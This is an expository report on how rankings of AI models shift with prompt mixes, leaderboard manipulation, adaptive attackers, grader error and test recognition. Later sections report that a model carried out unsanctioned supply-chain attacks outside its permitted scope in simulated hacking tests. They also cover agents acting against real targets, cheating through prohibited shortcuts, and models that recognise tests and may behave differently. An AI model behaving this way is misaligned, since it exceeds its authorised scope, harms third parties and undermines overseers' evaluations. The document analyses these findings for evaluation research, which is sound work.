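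### Song and Kim's algorithm

When the analyst also has to estimate the candidates' means, errors in the test runs can slow the growth of confidence. Song and Kim show that these errors matter only under distributions where the true best candidate wins, because an unlucky set of runs could make it seem to lose. Under a distribution where it loses, more test runs would not help, and the analyst needs deployment data to rule that distribution out. The best allocation therefore gives such distributions a vanishing share of the runs.

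The algorithm works from a finite list of plausible distributions:

1. Collect a few observations from each source and run every scenario a few times.
2. Update the posterior, then find the most probable distribution and the most probable best candidate.
3. Solve a linear programme for the share of the next batch that should go to each source of data and to each distribution. Every share has a small minimum, in case early results have misled the algorithm.
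4. Collect the data, make the runs, and return to step 2 until the budget is gone. An ordinary selection rule divides each distribution's runs among the candidates.

In Song and Kim's first experiments, ten candidates shared two sources of data, and the list contained 121 pairs of input parameters. They compared two versions of their algorithm with the method of Ungredda, Pearce and Branke, using a budget of 4,000. The second version uses kernel ridge regression to share results between similar distributions.

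| Correct selections | Value of information | Song and Kim | Song and Kim, with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and runs cost the same | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Second source costs twice as much | 93.5% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| Runs noisiest near the true parameters | 98.3% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| Runs least noisy near the true parameters | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The version with regression performed best in each of these, though often by a small margin. When all costs were equal, it spent about half the budget on data. Its calculations took 1 second, compared with 24 seconds for the value-of-information method. The difference would matter little to a developer whose test runs and labelling take days.

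If the true parameters lie between the points on a finite list, the posterior settles on the listed point closest to the truth as data accumulate, and a different candidate may win there. Song and Kim avoid this by adding the current best estimate to the list after each batch. With a coarse list, the algorithm also overestimates the distance to the nearest point where the winner changes, so it collects too little data. To locate that point more accurately, they predict the winner at thousands of additional points without running tests there.

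They tested these refinements on a food supply chain in which a planner can protect one of six processing centres against contamination. The planner learns ten contamination rates by inspecting product samples. The version that drew its extra points from the posterior found the right centre more reliably than the value-of-information method at every budget, and the version with only the coarse list did worst overall. The value-of-information method and both refined versions collected the most data on the route from the sixth centre to the retailers.

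### When the log is biased or usage changes

All these guarantees assume that the data are independent draws from the distribution the chosen candidate will face. If the log is biased, collecting more cases from it doesn't remove the bias and makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate of that distribution.

Suppose the developer builds the log from user reports, and users report multi-turn attacks more often than other requests. If these attacks are more than about 1.6 times as likely as other inputs to enter the log, B leads under the logged mix. If they are twice as likely, they make up 18% of the log instead of 10%, and the developer will typically be 95% sure that B is better after about 350 cases. A random sample of 150 cases from all traffic would be much better evidence than thousands of reports. A developer who knows the reporting rates could also correct the log by giving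 each reported multi-turn attack half the weight of other cases.

Wu and Zhou's moving average discards old test runs but keeps all the old data, because they assume that the input distribution itself never changes. If changing usage shifts that distribution, the developer has to discard or discount old data as well.

Suppose that, in the invented example, multi-turn attacks rise by half a percentage point a month while direct requests fall by the same amount, and multi-turn attacks now make up 13% of inputs. A's true lead over B has shrunk to 0.33 points. The developer has labelled 50 cases a month and must decide how many months of labels to use.

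| Logs used (invented example) | Error in A's favour from old data, in points | Standard error, in points | Typical total error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Last 6 months | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Last 3 months | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Six months is about the best choice, but the typical error is still larger than A's lead. If the log is limited by labelling rather than traffic, the developer would do better to label all 600 cases from the latest month, which gives a standard error of 0.26 points and no error from old data. Even a perfect estimate would soon be out of date, because at this rate of change B overtakes A within four months of the decision.

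## How far rankings of language models change with the prompts

In the invented example, moving 4.7% of inputs from direct requests to multi-turn attacks is enough to change which candidate is best. Some rankings of real language models change about as easily, while others have held when two-fifths of the test was replaced.

### When a change of prompts can change the order

Take two models, i and j. Let p_c be the share of category c in the inputs and g_c the lead of model i over model j in that category. The overall lead of i is Σ p_c g_c. If the shares change to p′_c and the leads to g′_c, the overall lead changes by

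Σ (p′_c − p_c) g_c + Σ p′_c (g′_c − g_c).

The first sum is the effect of changed shares, and the second is the effect of changed content, for example when real direct requests are harder than the test versions.

If model i leads in every category, no change of shares can put j ahead. If each model leads somewhere, moving a fraction r of the inputs between categories changes the overall lead by at most

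r × (largest g_c − smallest g_c).

For A and B in the invented example, the bracket is 3 − (−16) = 19, so A stays ahead under any shift smaller than 0.9/19, which is the 4.7% above. If A failed on 15% of multi-turn attacks instead of 30%, its overall lead would be 2.4 points and the bracket 4, so A would stay ahead under any shift smaller than 60%.

This limit applies only to changed shares. A change in content can reverse the order even when one model leads in every category.

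### Changing the mix on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Visitors choose the prompts, so anyone can shift the mix by entering more prompts of one kind.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) measures how far adding prompts in a single language can move a model in the rankings. The researchers chose a language that suited the model they wanted to promote and added up to 10,000 prompts, equal to about 10% of all the comparisons.

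| Model | Language of the added prompts | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38 | 23 |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46 | 32 |

Several other models reached the top five, and adding as few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank. A leaderboard could filter out a sudden influx of prompts in Scots, but the researchers could still raise a model by up to 14 places when they grouped prompts by whether these involved complexity, creativity, domain knowledge or mathematics.

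These effects come from changed shares, and they are close to a worst case because the researchers looked for the direction of change that helped each model most. Topic shares on Claude.ai have moved quickly enough that a 10% shift is not unusual. But ordinary changes in traffic rarely favour one particular model so consistently, so a typical shift of that size should move models by fewer places.

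Counting places can also exaggerate a change. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rankings on Arena, as the site is now called, for the second week of October 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked 26th overall and 11th for code, a difference of 15 places. But only 12 points separated second place from eleventh on the code board. A 12-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, and MiMo's score had a margin of error of ±18 points.

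The overall and code leaderboards were fairly similar at the top. Gemini 4 Argon led both, and seven of the top ten models overall were also in the top ten for code.

GPT-6 Astra ranked ninth for code and second for front-end development at the same effort setting, but its order relative to GPT-6.1 Sol, which was on both boards, did not clearly reverse. Astra was 3 points behind Sol for code, well within the margin of error, and 31 points ahead for front-end work.

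### A separate ranking for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, take the idea of categories to its limit by producing a ranking for every prompt. They trained a language model on votes from Chatbot Arena to read a prompt and output one number θ for each model under comparison. The predicted probability that voters prefer model i to model j on that prompt is then

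1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. An ordinary leaderboard fits one set of θ's to all the votes, but here the θ's depend on the prompt.

Frick and colleagues also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model that is expected to do best on it. The router took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. A router could at most match a model that was best on every prompt, so the result is good evidence that the best model varied with the prompt.

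Routing different types of input to different models could spare a developer much of the trouble with uncertain shares. In the invented example, a router that sent direct requests and templates to A and multi-turn attacks to C would fail on 3.6% of inputs in ordinary traffic and 7.6% in a campaign, compared with 5.6% and 10% for the best single candidate. No single candidate does better than this router under any mix of inputs.

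A multi-turn attack may begin with an innocent message, which makes it hard for the router to recognise. If the router recognises only a fraction q of these attacks and sends the rest to A, its failure rate in a campaign is 19.6 − 12q percent. It therefore has to recognise at least 80% of them to do as well as C.

### Near ties and selective reporting

The top of a leaderboard can change without any change in the mix of prompts. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) presents a method for finding the votes with the most influence on a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, removing two human votes made GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview swap first and second place. A stronger model, used as a judge, labeled both votes as unlike what a typical user would prefer.

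Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. But the swap still shows that the two models were practically tied, so a developer would have lost little by choosing either. Neither human voters nor language model judges consistently gave the more robust ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes another way a published ranking can mislead. Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points.

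Part of such a gain is luck, because the highest of several noisy averages usually overstates the true value. The best of ten normally distributed scores lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of ten identical versions would score only about 8 points above the mean. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65, which must come mostly from real differences between the versions.

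If the versions really differ, the one the company publishes may deserve its high score with the Arena's voters. The comparison is still unfair to companies that could submit only one version, and the version that best suits those voters may not suit a developer's users. The researchers also submitted identical or nearly identical models to the real leaderboard and found that this alone could produce an advantage.

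### Rewriting the prompts

The prompts can change even when the mix of categories stays fixed. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) isolates this kind of change by rewriting the test texts in several ways, such as expanding, summarising or translating them, and ranking the models again on each dataset. It tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, rather than chat models.

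They measured agreement between rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is

1 − 2 × (fraction of pairs that change order),

if there are no ties. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.555 on English data and 0.761 on multilingual data, so rewriting reversed about 22% of the pairs in English and 12% in the multilingual tests.

Because a language model's rewriting is partly random, the researchers ran it three times. The rankings from the three runs agreed with each other more closely than with the original ranking, so randomness was not the main cause of the reordering. The mildest change, translating a text into another language and back, preserved the order best. Expanding texts caused more reordering than summarising them.

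Changing the instructions around a question can also change the ranking. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) uses HELM, a collection of benchmarks that normally gives every model the same fixed prompt. The paper keeps the questions but replaces the fixed prompt with several structured ones, including some that ask the model to reason step by step. Scores rose by an average of 6%, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

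The developer controls part of this uncertainty, because the developer writes the instructions that surround users' requests. It is therefore better to test each model with the instructions it would have in the finished product, and to treat the two as one candidate. A ranking under one shared prompt may place a model too low because of a format that nobody would use with it.

### Training before testing

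Rankings on two benchmarks can also disagree because some models have been trained more on one of the tasks. One response, called *train-before-test*, is to train every model on a task before testing it. Earlier versions fine-tuned each model on training examples from the benchmark, which made inconsistent rankings on related tasks agree more closely.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. Before this training, the models ranked differently on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. After every model had gone through the training, the two rankings agreed much more closely. The researchers also checked that the training did not disrupt rankings that already agreed. GSM8K and a variant of it,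 GSM-plus-mini, ranked the models in much the same way before and after.

These results suggest that some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in how familiar models are with a task, rather than from lasting differences in ability. This is useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune the chosen model on the product's own task, because a ranking of models after training on a related benchmark may carry over to that task.

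A developer who will release a model as it is should be more cautious. Users will encounter any failures caused by unfamiliar kinds of request, so the direct ranking is the relevant one. Both pairs of benchmarks also consist of mathematics problems, so the agreement between them is weak evidence about rankings on a mix of coding, writing and attacks.

### One index before and after a change of tests

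More recent evidence comes from the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models. In September 2026, the company moved the index from version 4.1.1 to 4.2 and then to 4.3 within a few days. The models stayed the same, but tests new to the index now carried 40% of the weight.

A fair comparison has to hold each model's effort setting fixed, because more effort usually means a higher score. Under version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 58 at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, a larger difference than the gaps between the leading models. The table therefore uses only maximum effort, though the setting is less certain for Astra's score of 61 before the change. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes that score when comparing Astra with other models at maximum effort, but does not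 state Astra's own setting.

| Model, at maximum effort | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |

All the scores fell, mostly because the new tests are harder. The first four models kept their order relative to one another, but Astra, which had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at the bottom of this group, rose to tie with Fable 5.1 for first place.

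The change came in two steps, which helps to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the tests. In version 4.2, the weight on general tasks rose from 18% to 30%, while agentic work, coding and science each lost four percentage points. The company also added two tests, AA-Briefcase for long office projects and GDP.pdf for professional documents, and dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered. Astra's lead over Sol grew from zero to 4 points, but this step changed both the weights and the tests.

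In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis kept every weight and replaced two tests with new ones from the same categories. The harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and a test on business workflows replaced one on banking. Artificial Analysis changed nothing else apart from some technical details of how it ran the tests. These changes brought Astra level with Fable 5.1 and widened its lead over Sol to 6 points.

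The older Terminal-Bench had little room left to separate strong models, with Fable 5.1 scoring 91.4% and Muse Spark 1.3 scoring 86%. On the new version, Astra scored 59.1%, Fable 5.1 52.0% and Sol 39.9%. With a weight of 10%, the new version contributes 1.9 points to Astra's lead over Sol.

A second large part of the lead comes from a test that was already in the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), when Astra didn't get a question right, it gave a false answer 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. This difference is worth about 2.1 points at the new weight of 5%, up from 1.6 at the old weight of 4%. The change in weight therefore adds only about 0.4 points, so for these two tests, the new content mattered more than the new weights.

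The scores of Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 show why a ranking can stay the same despite so much change. Before the switch, the following five tests made up 70% of the index. The Muse Spark scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

| Test under version 4.1.1 | Weight | Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks | 20% | 1,853 Elo | 1,754 Elo |
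| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 91.4% | 86% |
| τ³-Banking, customer service | 14% | 47% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 12% | 59.1% | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy of knowledge | 8% | 67.2% | 44% |

Fable 5.1 was ahead on all of these except the banking test. A developer could change the weights a good deal without reversing the order, unless they weighted customer service very heavily. Version 4.3 removed the banking test, and Fable 5.1's overall lead grew from 4 points to 5.

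By contrast, Fable 5.1 and Astra tie overall. Fable 5.1 does better on AA-Briefcase and scientific programming, and Astra on Terminal-Bench and business workflows, so almost any change in the weights will put one of them ahead. A developer should choose between them using the tests closest to the product, or by cost, since Astra averaged $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 averaged $7.63.

An earlier revision of the index, in August, had smaller effects. Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade three of the tests and updated the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest gain was 2.7 points, for an earlier version of Muse Spark.

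The next major revision was version 5.0, in late October. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its weights were not yet available. The article attributes the change to private tests, where training on the published questions can't help a model.

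That explanation is only partly convincing. According to the article, the gap is most striking on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science. Neither test is among the private ones, which Artificial Analysis gives 60% of the weight. The new tests are also harder and cover different work, which could widen the gap even if no model had trained on published questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, but had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

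New models also change the rankings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place with a score of 65. A developer who spends months carefully comparing the September candidates may find that none of them is still the obvious one to consider.

### From a leaderboard to a choice for one product

The method by Tolochinsky and colleagues, like the others described at the start, takes the benchmark's questions as given. Prompt-specific rankings could supply what a procedure for uncertain inputs needs. A developer could proceed as follows:

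1. Take a random sample of prompts from the product's own logs.
2. Predict, for each prompt, the probability that users prefer one model to another.
3. Average the predictions over the sample, and calculate a standard error from how much they vary between prompts.
4. Drop every model that trails another by more than a margin based on that standard error, as Song and Nelson's procedure does.

The developer would need a fairly large log of prompts to separate close rivals. On Arena's code board, second and tenth place were 11 points apart, which means the second-place model would be expected to win 51.6% of comparisons between the two. Suppose the predicted probability of winning varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure). Even if every prediction were exactly right, the developer would then need about 600 logged prompts before a lead of that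 size exceeded 1.96 standard errors.

The predictions will contain errors that do not shrink as the log grows. Frick and colleagues trained their model on prompts from Arena's visitors, so it may predict badly for kinds of requests that those visitors rarely make. The model also predicts which answer people prefer, and a user who asks for something harmful may well prefer the answer that a safety evaluator would count as a failure. A developer who wants the lowest rate of harmful answers would therefore have to train the predictor on safety judgements instead of votes.

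## Safety rankings when attackers or the tested system respond

The procedures described so far allow for uncertain inputs, but they assume that the inputs do not depend on which candidate the developer releases. This assumption does not hold when attackers look for the released system's weaknesses. The procedures also assume that a candidate fails as often in use as in tests on the same inputs, which does not hold if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

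### Attackers who adapt to the released system

In the invented example, an attacker who tries direct requests, jailbreak templates and multi-turn attacks against A will soon settle on multi-turn attacks, which succeed most often. If every input came from such an attacker, a candidate's mean failure rate would be

max over c of (failure rate of candidate i in category c),

which is 30% for A, 14% for B and 10% for C. Worst-case selection uses a similar score as a precaution against an unknown mix, but here the maximum is a forecast of what attackers will do.

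Most inputs don't come from attackers. Let a be the fraction that comes from attackers who adapt, and let the rest be ordinary traffic, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. The mean failure rates, in percent, are then

A: 5.6 + 24.4a, B: 6.5 + 7.5a, C: 10.

A is best when adaptive attackers send less than 5.3% of inputs, B is best between 5.3% and 46.7%, and C is best above 46.7%. These thresholds treat all failures as equally harmful. If an attacker's success does ten times as much harm as any other failure, the thresholds fall to 0.6% and 8%.

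A developer who relies on deployment logs can choose the wrong system, because the logs record attacks on the previous one. Suppose adaptive attackers send 30% of inputs, and they all used direct requests because the previous system was weakest on those. The log then has shares of 79%, 14% and 7%, under which A fails on 4.5% of inputs and B on 6.1%. The developer releases A, the attackers switch to multi-turn attacks, and A fails on 12.9% of inputs, whereas B would have failed on 8.8%. A larger log would not have helped, because the log was accurate but releasing A changed the traffic.

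A *threat model* states who attacks a system, with what access, effort and aims. A developer who is unsure which threat model applies can assign a probability to each. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no adaptive attackers and a 30% chance that they send 30% of inputs. Each system's mean is linear in a, the share of inputs that adaptive attackers send, so its average across the threat models depends only on the expected value of a, which is 9%. B has the lowest average, 7.2% compared with 7.8% for A, although A has a 70% chance of being the best.

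### Comparing attack success rates

Evaluators usually report resistance to attack as an *attack success rate*, the fraction of harmful goals that the attacks achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. The paper defines a threat model as a criterion for success, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The measured rate estimates a probability that depends on all three, and on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts.

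Their main example is an earlier study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a rival one on the same Llama 2 model. The first attack produced 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the second produced a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two figures measure different things.

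Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that study. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings of the model. With 49 responses per request, it rose as they made the model's output more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success on each attempt. In another experiment, they asked the smaller Llama 2 model each of 160 questions 50 times, without any attack, and succeeded on 83%. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison reportedly succeeded on 88% with that model. The graders differed, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but the sophisticated attack may have achieved little more than repeated asking.

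The number of attempts can also change which system looks safer. Suppose that B's 14% failure rate on multi-turn attacks comes from a fixed 14% of goals on which it always fails, while C has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. C is safer against one attempt. But an attacker achieves 19% of goals against C with two attempts and 65% with ten, while the rate against B stays at 14%. If B instead had a 14% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, an attacker with ten attempts would achieve 78% of goals against it, and C would still be safer. A developer can't tell these cases apart without testing the same goals repeatedly.

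The 160 questions above were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that many did not. Of ten about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that gives useful answers to the harmless ones gets a worse safety score for it.

Then there is the grader, usually another language model. If it detects a fraction TPR of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

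TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the grader detects 76% of harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

Smaller differences in the grader's error rates can reverse a close ranking. In the invented example, suppose the grader detects 90% of harmful answers from both B and C, but wrongly flags 2% of B's harmless answers and 6% of C's. On multi-turn attacks, B's measured rate is 14.3% and C's is 14.4%, so C loses its four-point lead. The developer can correct the error by having people label a sample of answers from each system, estimating the grader's two rates for each system separately, and solving the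 formula for α.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares attacks by how well they separate a safe model from an unsafe one, so a strong attack isn't necessarily a good test. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts that an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 times and a safe one half as often. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failed attempt gives no evidence about whether the model is safe. For the same reason, a developer learns little about the order of A, B and C from an attack that defeats all three.

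### A case from the UK AI Security Institute

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a comparison of three OpenAI models that illustrates how much a safety ranking depends on the test conditions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model a difficult hacking challenge against a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers counted how often each model tried, without being asked, to put malicious code into an open-source project outside the challenge. Other language models simulated all the tools and websites, so no real attack took place.

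A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have raised the rates.

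The scenarios resembled a real incident in July, when AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol.

Souly and colleagues switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs meant to block such activity, and think the classifiers would have stopped much of what they saw. The result therefore ranks the models and can't show which of the products OpenAI sells is safer, because the classifiers may catch one model's attempts more reliably than another's.

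The choice of scenarios could have biased the comparison too. Souly and colleagues separated out the ten of 100 scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early tests, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range. Comparing the models only on those ten would have been unfair to Astra, because the researchers had picked them for Astra's failures rather than Sol's.

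They used those ten for further experiments on Astra. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A developer who writes explicit instructions should expect a much lower rate than the headline rate. The experiment doesn't show how much the same sentence would lower Sol's rate, so the ranking under explicit instructions remains uncertain.

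Supervision might matter even more. In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, but Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Astra also often attacked without asking, so supervision would probably not have prevented all of its attacks.

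The order was reversed on more ordinary work. OpenAI ran a simulation with internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

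Each ranking can be right for the inputs it was based on. If Sol had the same number of tasks as Astra, its rate of serious flags was about 0.07 percentage points higher, while Astra's attack rate in AISI's scenarios was 22.9 points higher than Sol's. If a flag and an attack are equally bad, Astra would do worse overall once about one task in 320 resembled AISI's scenarios. The calculation is rough because the two tests counted different behaviour and used different graders. But it shows that a developer could reasonably prefer Astra for routine programming and Sol for unsupervised security work with the classifiers off.

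Even within hacking tests, the differences between models depend on what evaluators count. AISI also measured cheating, such as taking prohibited shortcuts to a solution. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (from 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol. If GPT-5.5 and Sol had about as many runs, the 1.2-point gap between them would be well within sampling noise.

AISI's later tests measure what these models can do rather than what they do without being asked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. The result is good evidence that the newer models are more capable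 attackers, but a real defender could change how often each model succeeds.

### When the model recognises the test

AISI's main concern about its September result was that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Souly and colleagues found that Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its environment were simulated, sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, and occasionally pointed out real errors in the simulation. It made such comments more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 did, which may explain part of the difference in attack rates.

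They still consider the behaviour worrying. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and sometimes claimed to find errors that weren't there. In one case, it called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The simulation may therefore have been an excuse rather than the cause. An attack outside the permitted scope also breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real.

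*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking 12 models which transcripts in a mixed set came from tests and which came from deployment. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families they tested, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic work.

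These scores depend on the test as well. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between many of the models. The source of the deployment transcripts could also change the models' order.

Another approach is to look for signs of recognition inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. For all six, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't prove that the models use it when deciding what to do.

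Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite findings from 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, which suggests that such statements are a poor guide to the size of the problem. Hua and colleagues showed that the problem is possible, though in a model they had deliberately trained to act differently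 in tests. They then adjusted its activations, which made it act in tests as it did with real users.

In one case, an outside evaluator decided not to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### Why reweighting the test items does not help

Earlier, a developer could correct wrong shares by giving some test results more weight. That correction assumes that each result is a fair measure of how the candidate would behave on the same input in use. If candidate i recognises test item x with probability r_i(x), its measured failure rate on that item is

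m_i(x) = [1 − r_i(x)] p_i(x) + r_i(x) q_i(x),

where p_i(x) is its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test and q_i(x) its rate when it does. If the candidate never mistakes a real user for a tester, the developer needs the average of p_i over deployment inputs. Reweighting changes the average of m_i but can't separate p_i from q_i.

Suppose two versions of A give identical answers in every test, but with real users one behaves as it did in the tests and the other fails twice as often. Every weighting of the tests gives the two versions the same score, even though the second is much more dangerous.

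A fairly small error can change the choice. Under ordinary traffic, A's measured failure rate is 5.6% and B's is 6.5%. Suppose B never recognises a test, while A recognises the same fraction r of tests in every category and never fails on those. A's failure rate in use is then 5.6/(1 − r) percent, which is worse than B's once r exceeds about 14%.

If recognising the test lowered every candidate's rate by the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same, as it does when wrong inputs cause a shared error. Li and colleagues' results make an equal reduction unlikely when a developer compares an old model with a new one, because the new one is usually better at recognising tests. The direction of the error is also uncertain. A model might behave well because it predicts that evaluators will read its answers, or badly because it treats a simulated attack as harmless.

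A developer can't rely on what candidates say about being tested to identify and discard the items they recognise, and the remaining items may omit exactly the attacks that matter. Adding more recognisable tests wouldn't help either. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the combined results can reveal no more about its safety than that policy does.

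### Tests built from real traffic

Replaying deployment conversations is a better remedy because it makes the tests more realistic. In OpenAI's method, described earlier, the user's messages come from real conversations, so they don't have the artificial wording that can reveal to the system that it is being tested.

The rest of the conversation may still provide clues. Li and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts from each of the six. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Although all the transcripts were real, which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages barely reduced this effect. The researchers therefore recommend using transcripts from the same family as the model being tested. A developer comparing models from different companies may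 not have such transcripts for every model, and shared transcripts could look more natural to some models than to others.

Agentic work is harder to replay because the tools and websites have to respond to whatever the new model does. Another model that simulates them can make the kind of mistakes that Astra detected. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests of Astra.

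Replaying logged attacks also doesn't test how a model handles attackers who adapt, because the logged messages stay the same whatever the new model replies. The developer needs red-teamers who spend the same amount of time attacking each candidate and look for its particular weaknesses.

After release, the developer can compare the predicted failure rate with the real one, but only for the system it released. A small trial of several candidates would give direct evidence about all of them. If the developer randomly assigned real conversations to A and B and could judge every answer correctly, about 11,000 conversations with each would give an 80% chance of establishing A's 0.9-point lead with 95% confidence. The trial would expose real users to failures and miss rare disasters. Attackers might also wait for the full release or not yet know which system they were facing.

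### What a fixed threat model still supports

An evaluator cannot anticipate every attack but can state the requests, the number of attempts, the grader and the safeguards, and rank the candidates under those conditions. Others can then repeat the test and check the result. Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism does not rule out such rankings if the conditions are comparable and the measurements valid.

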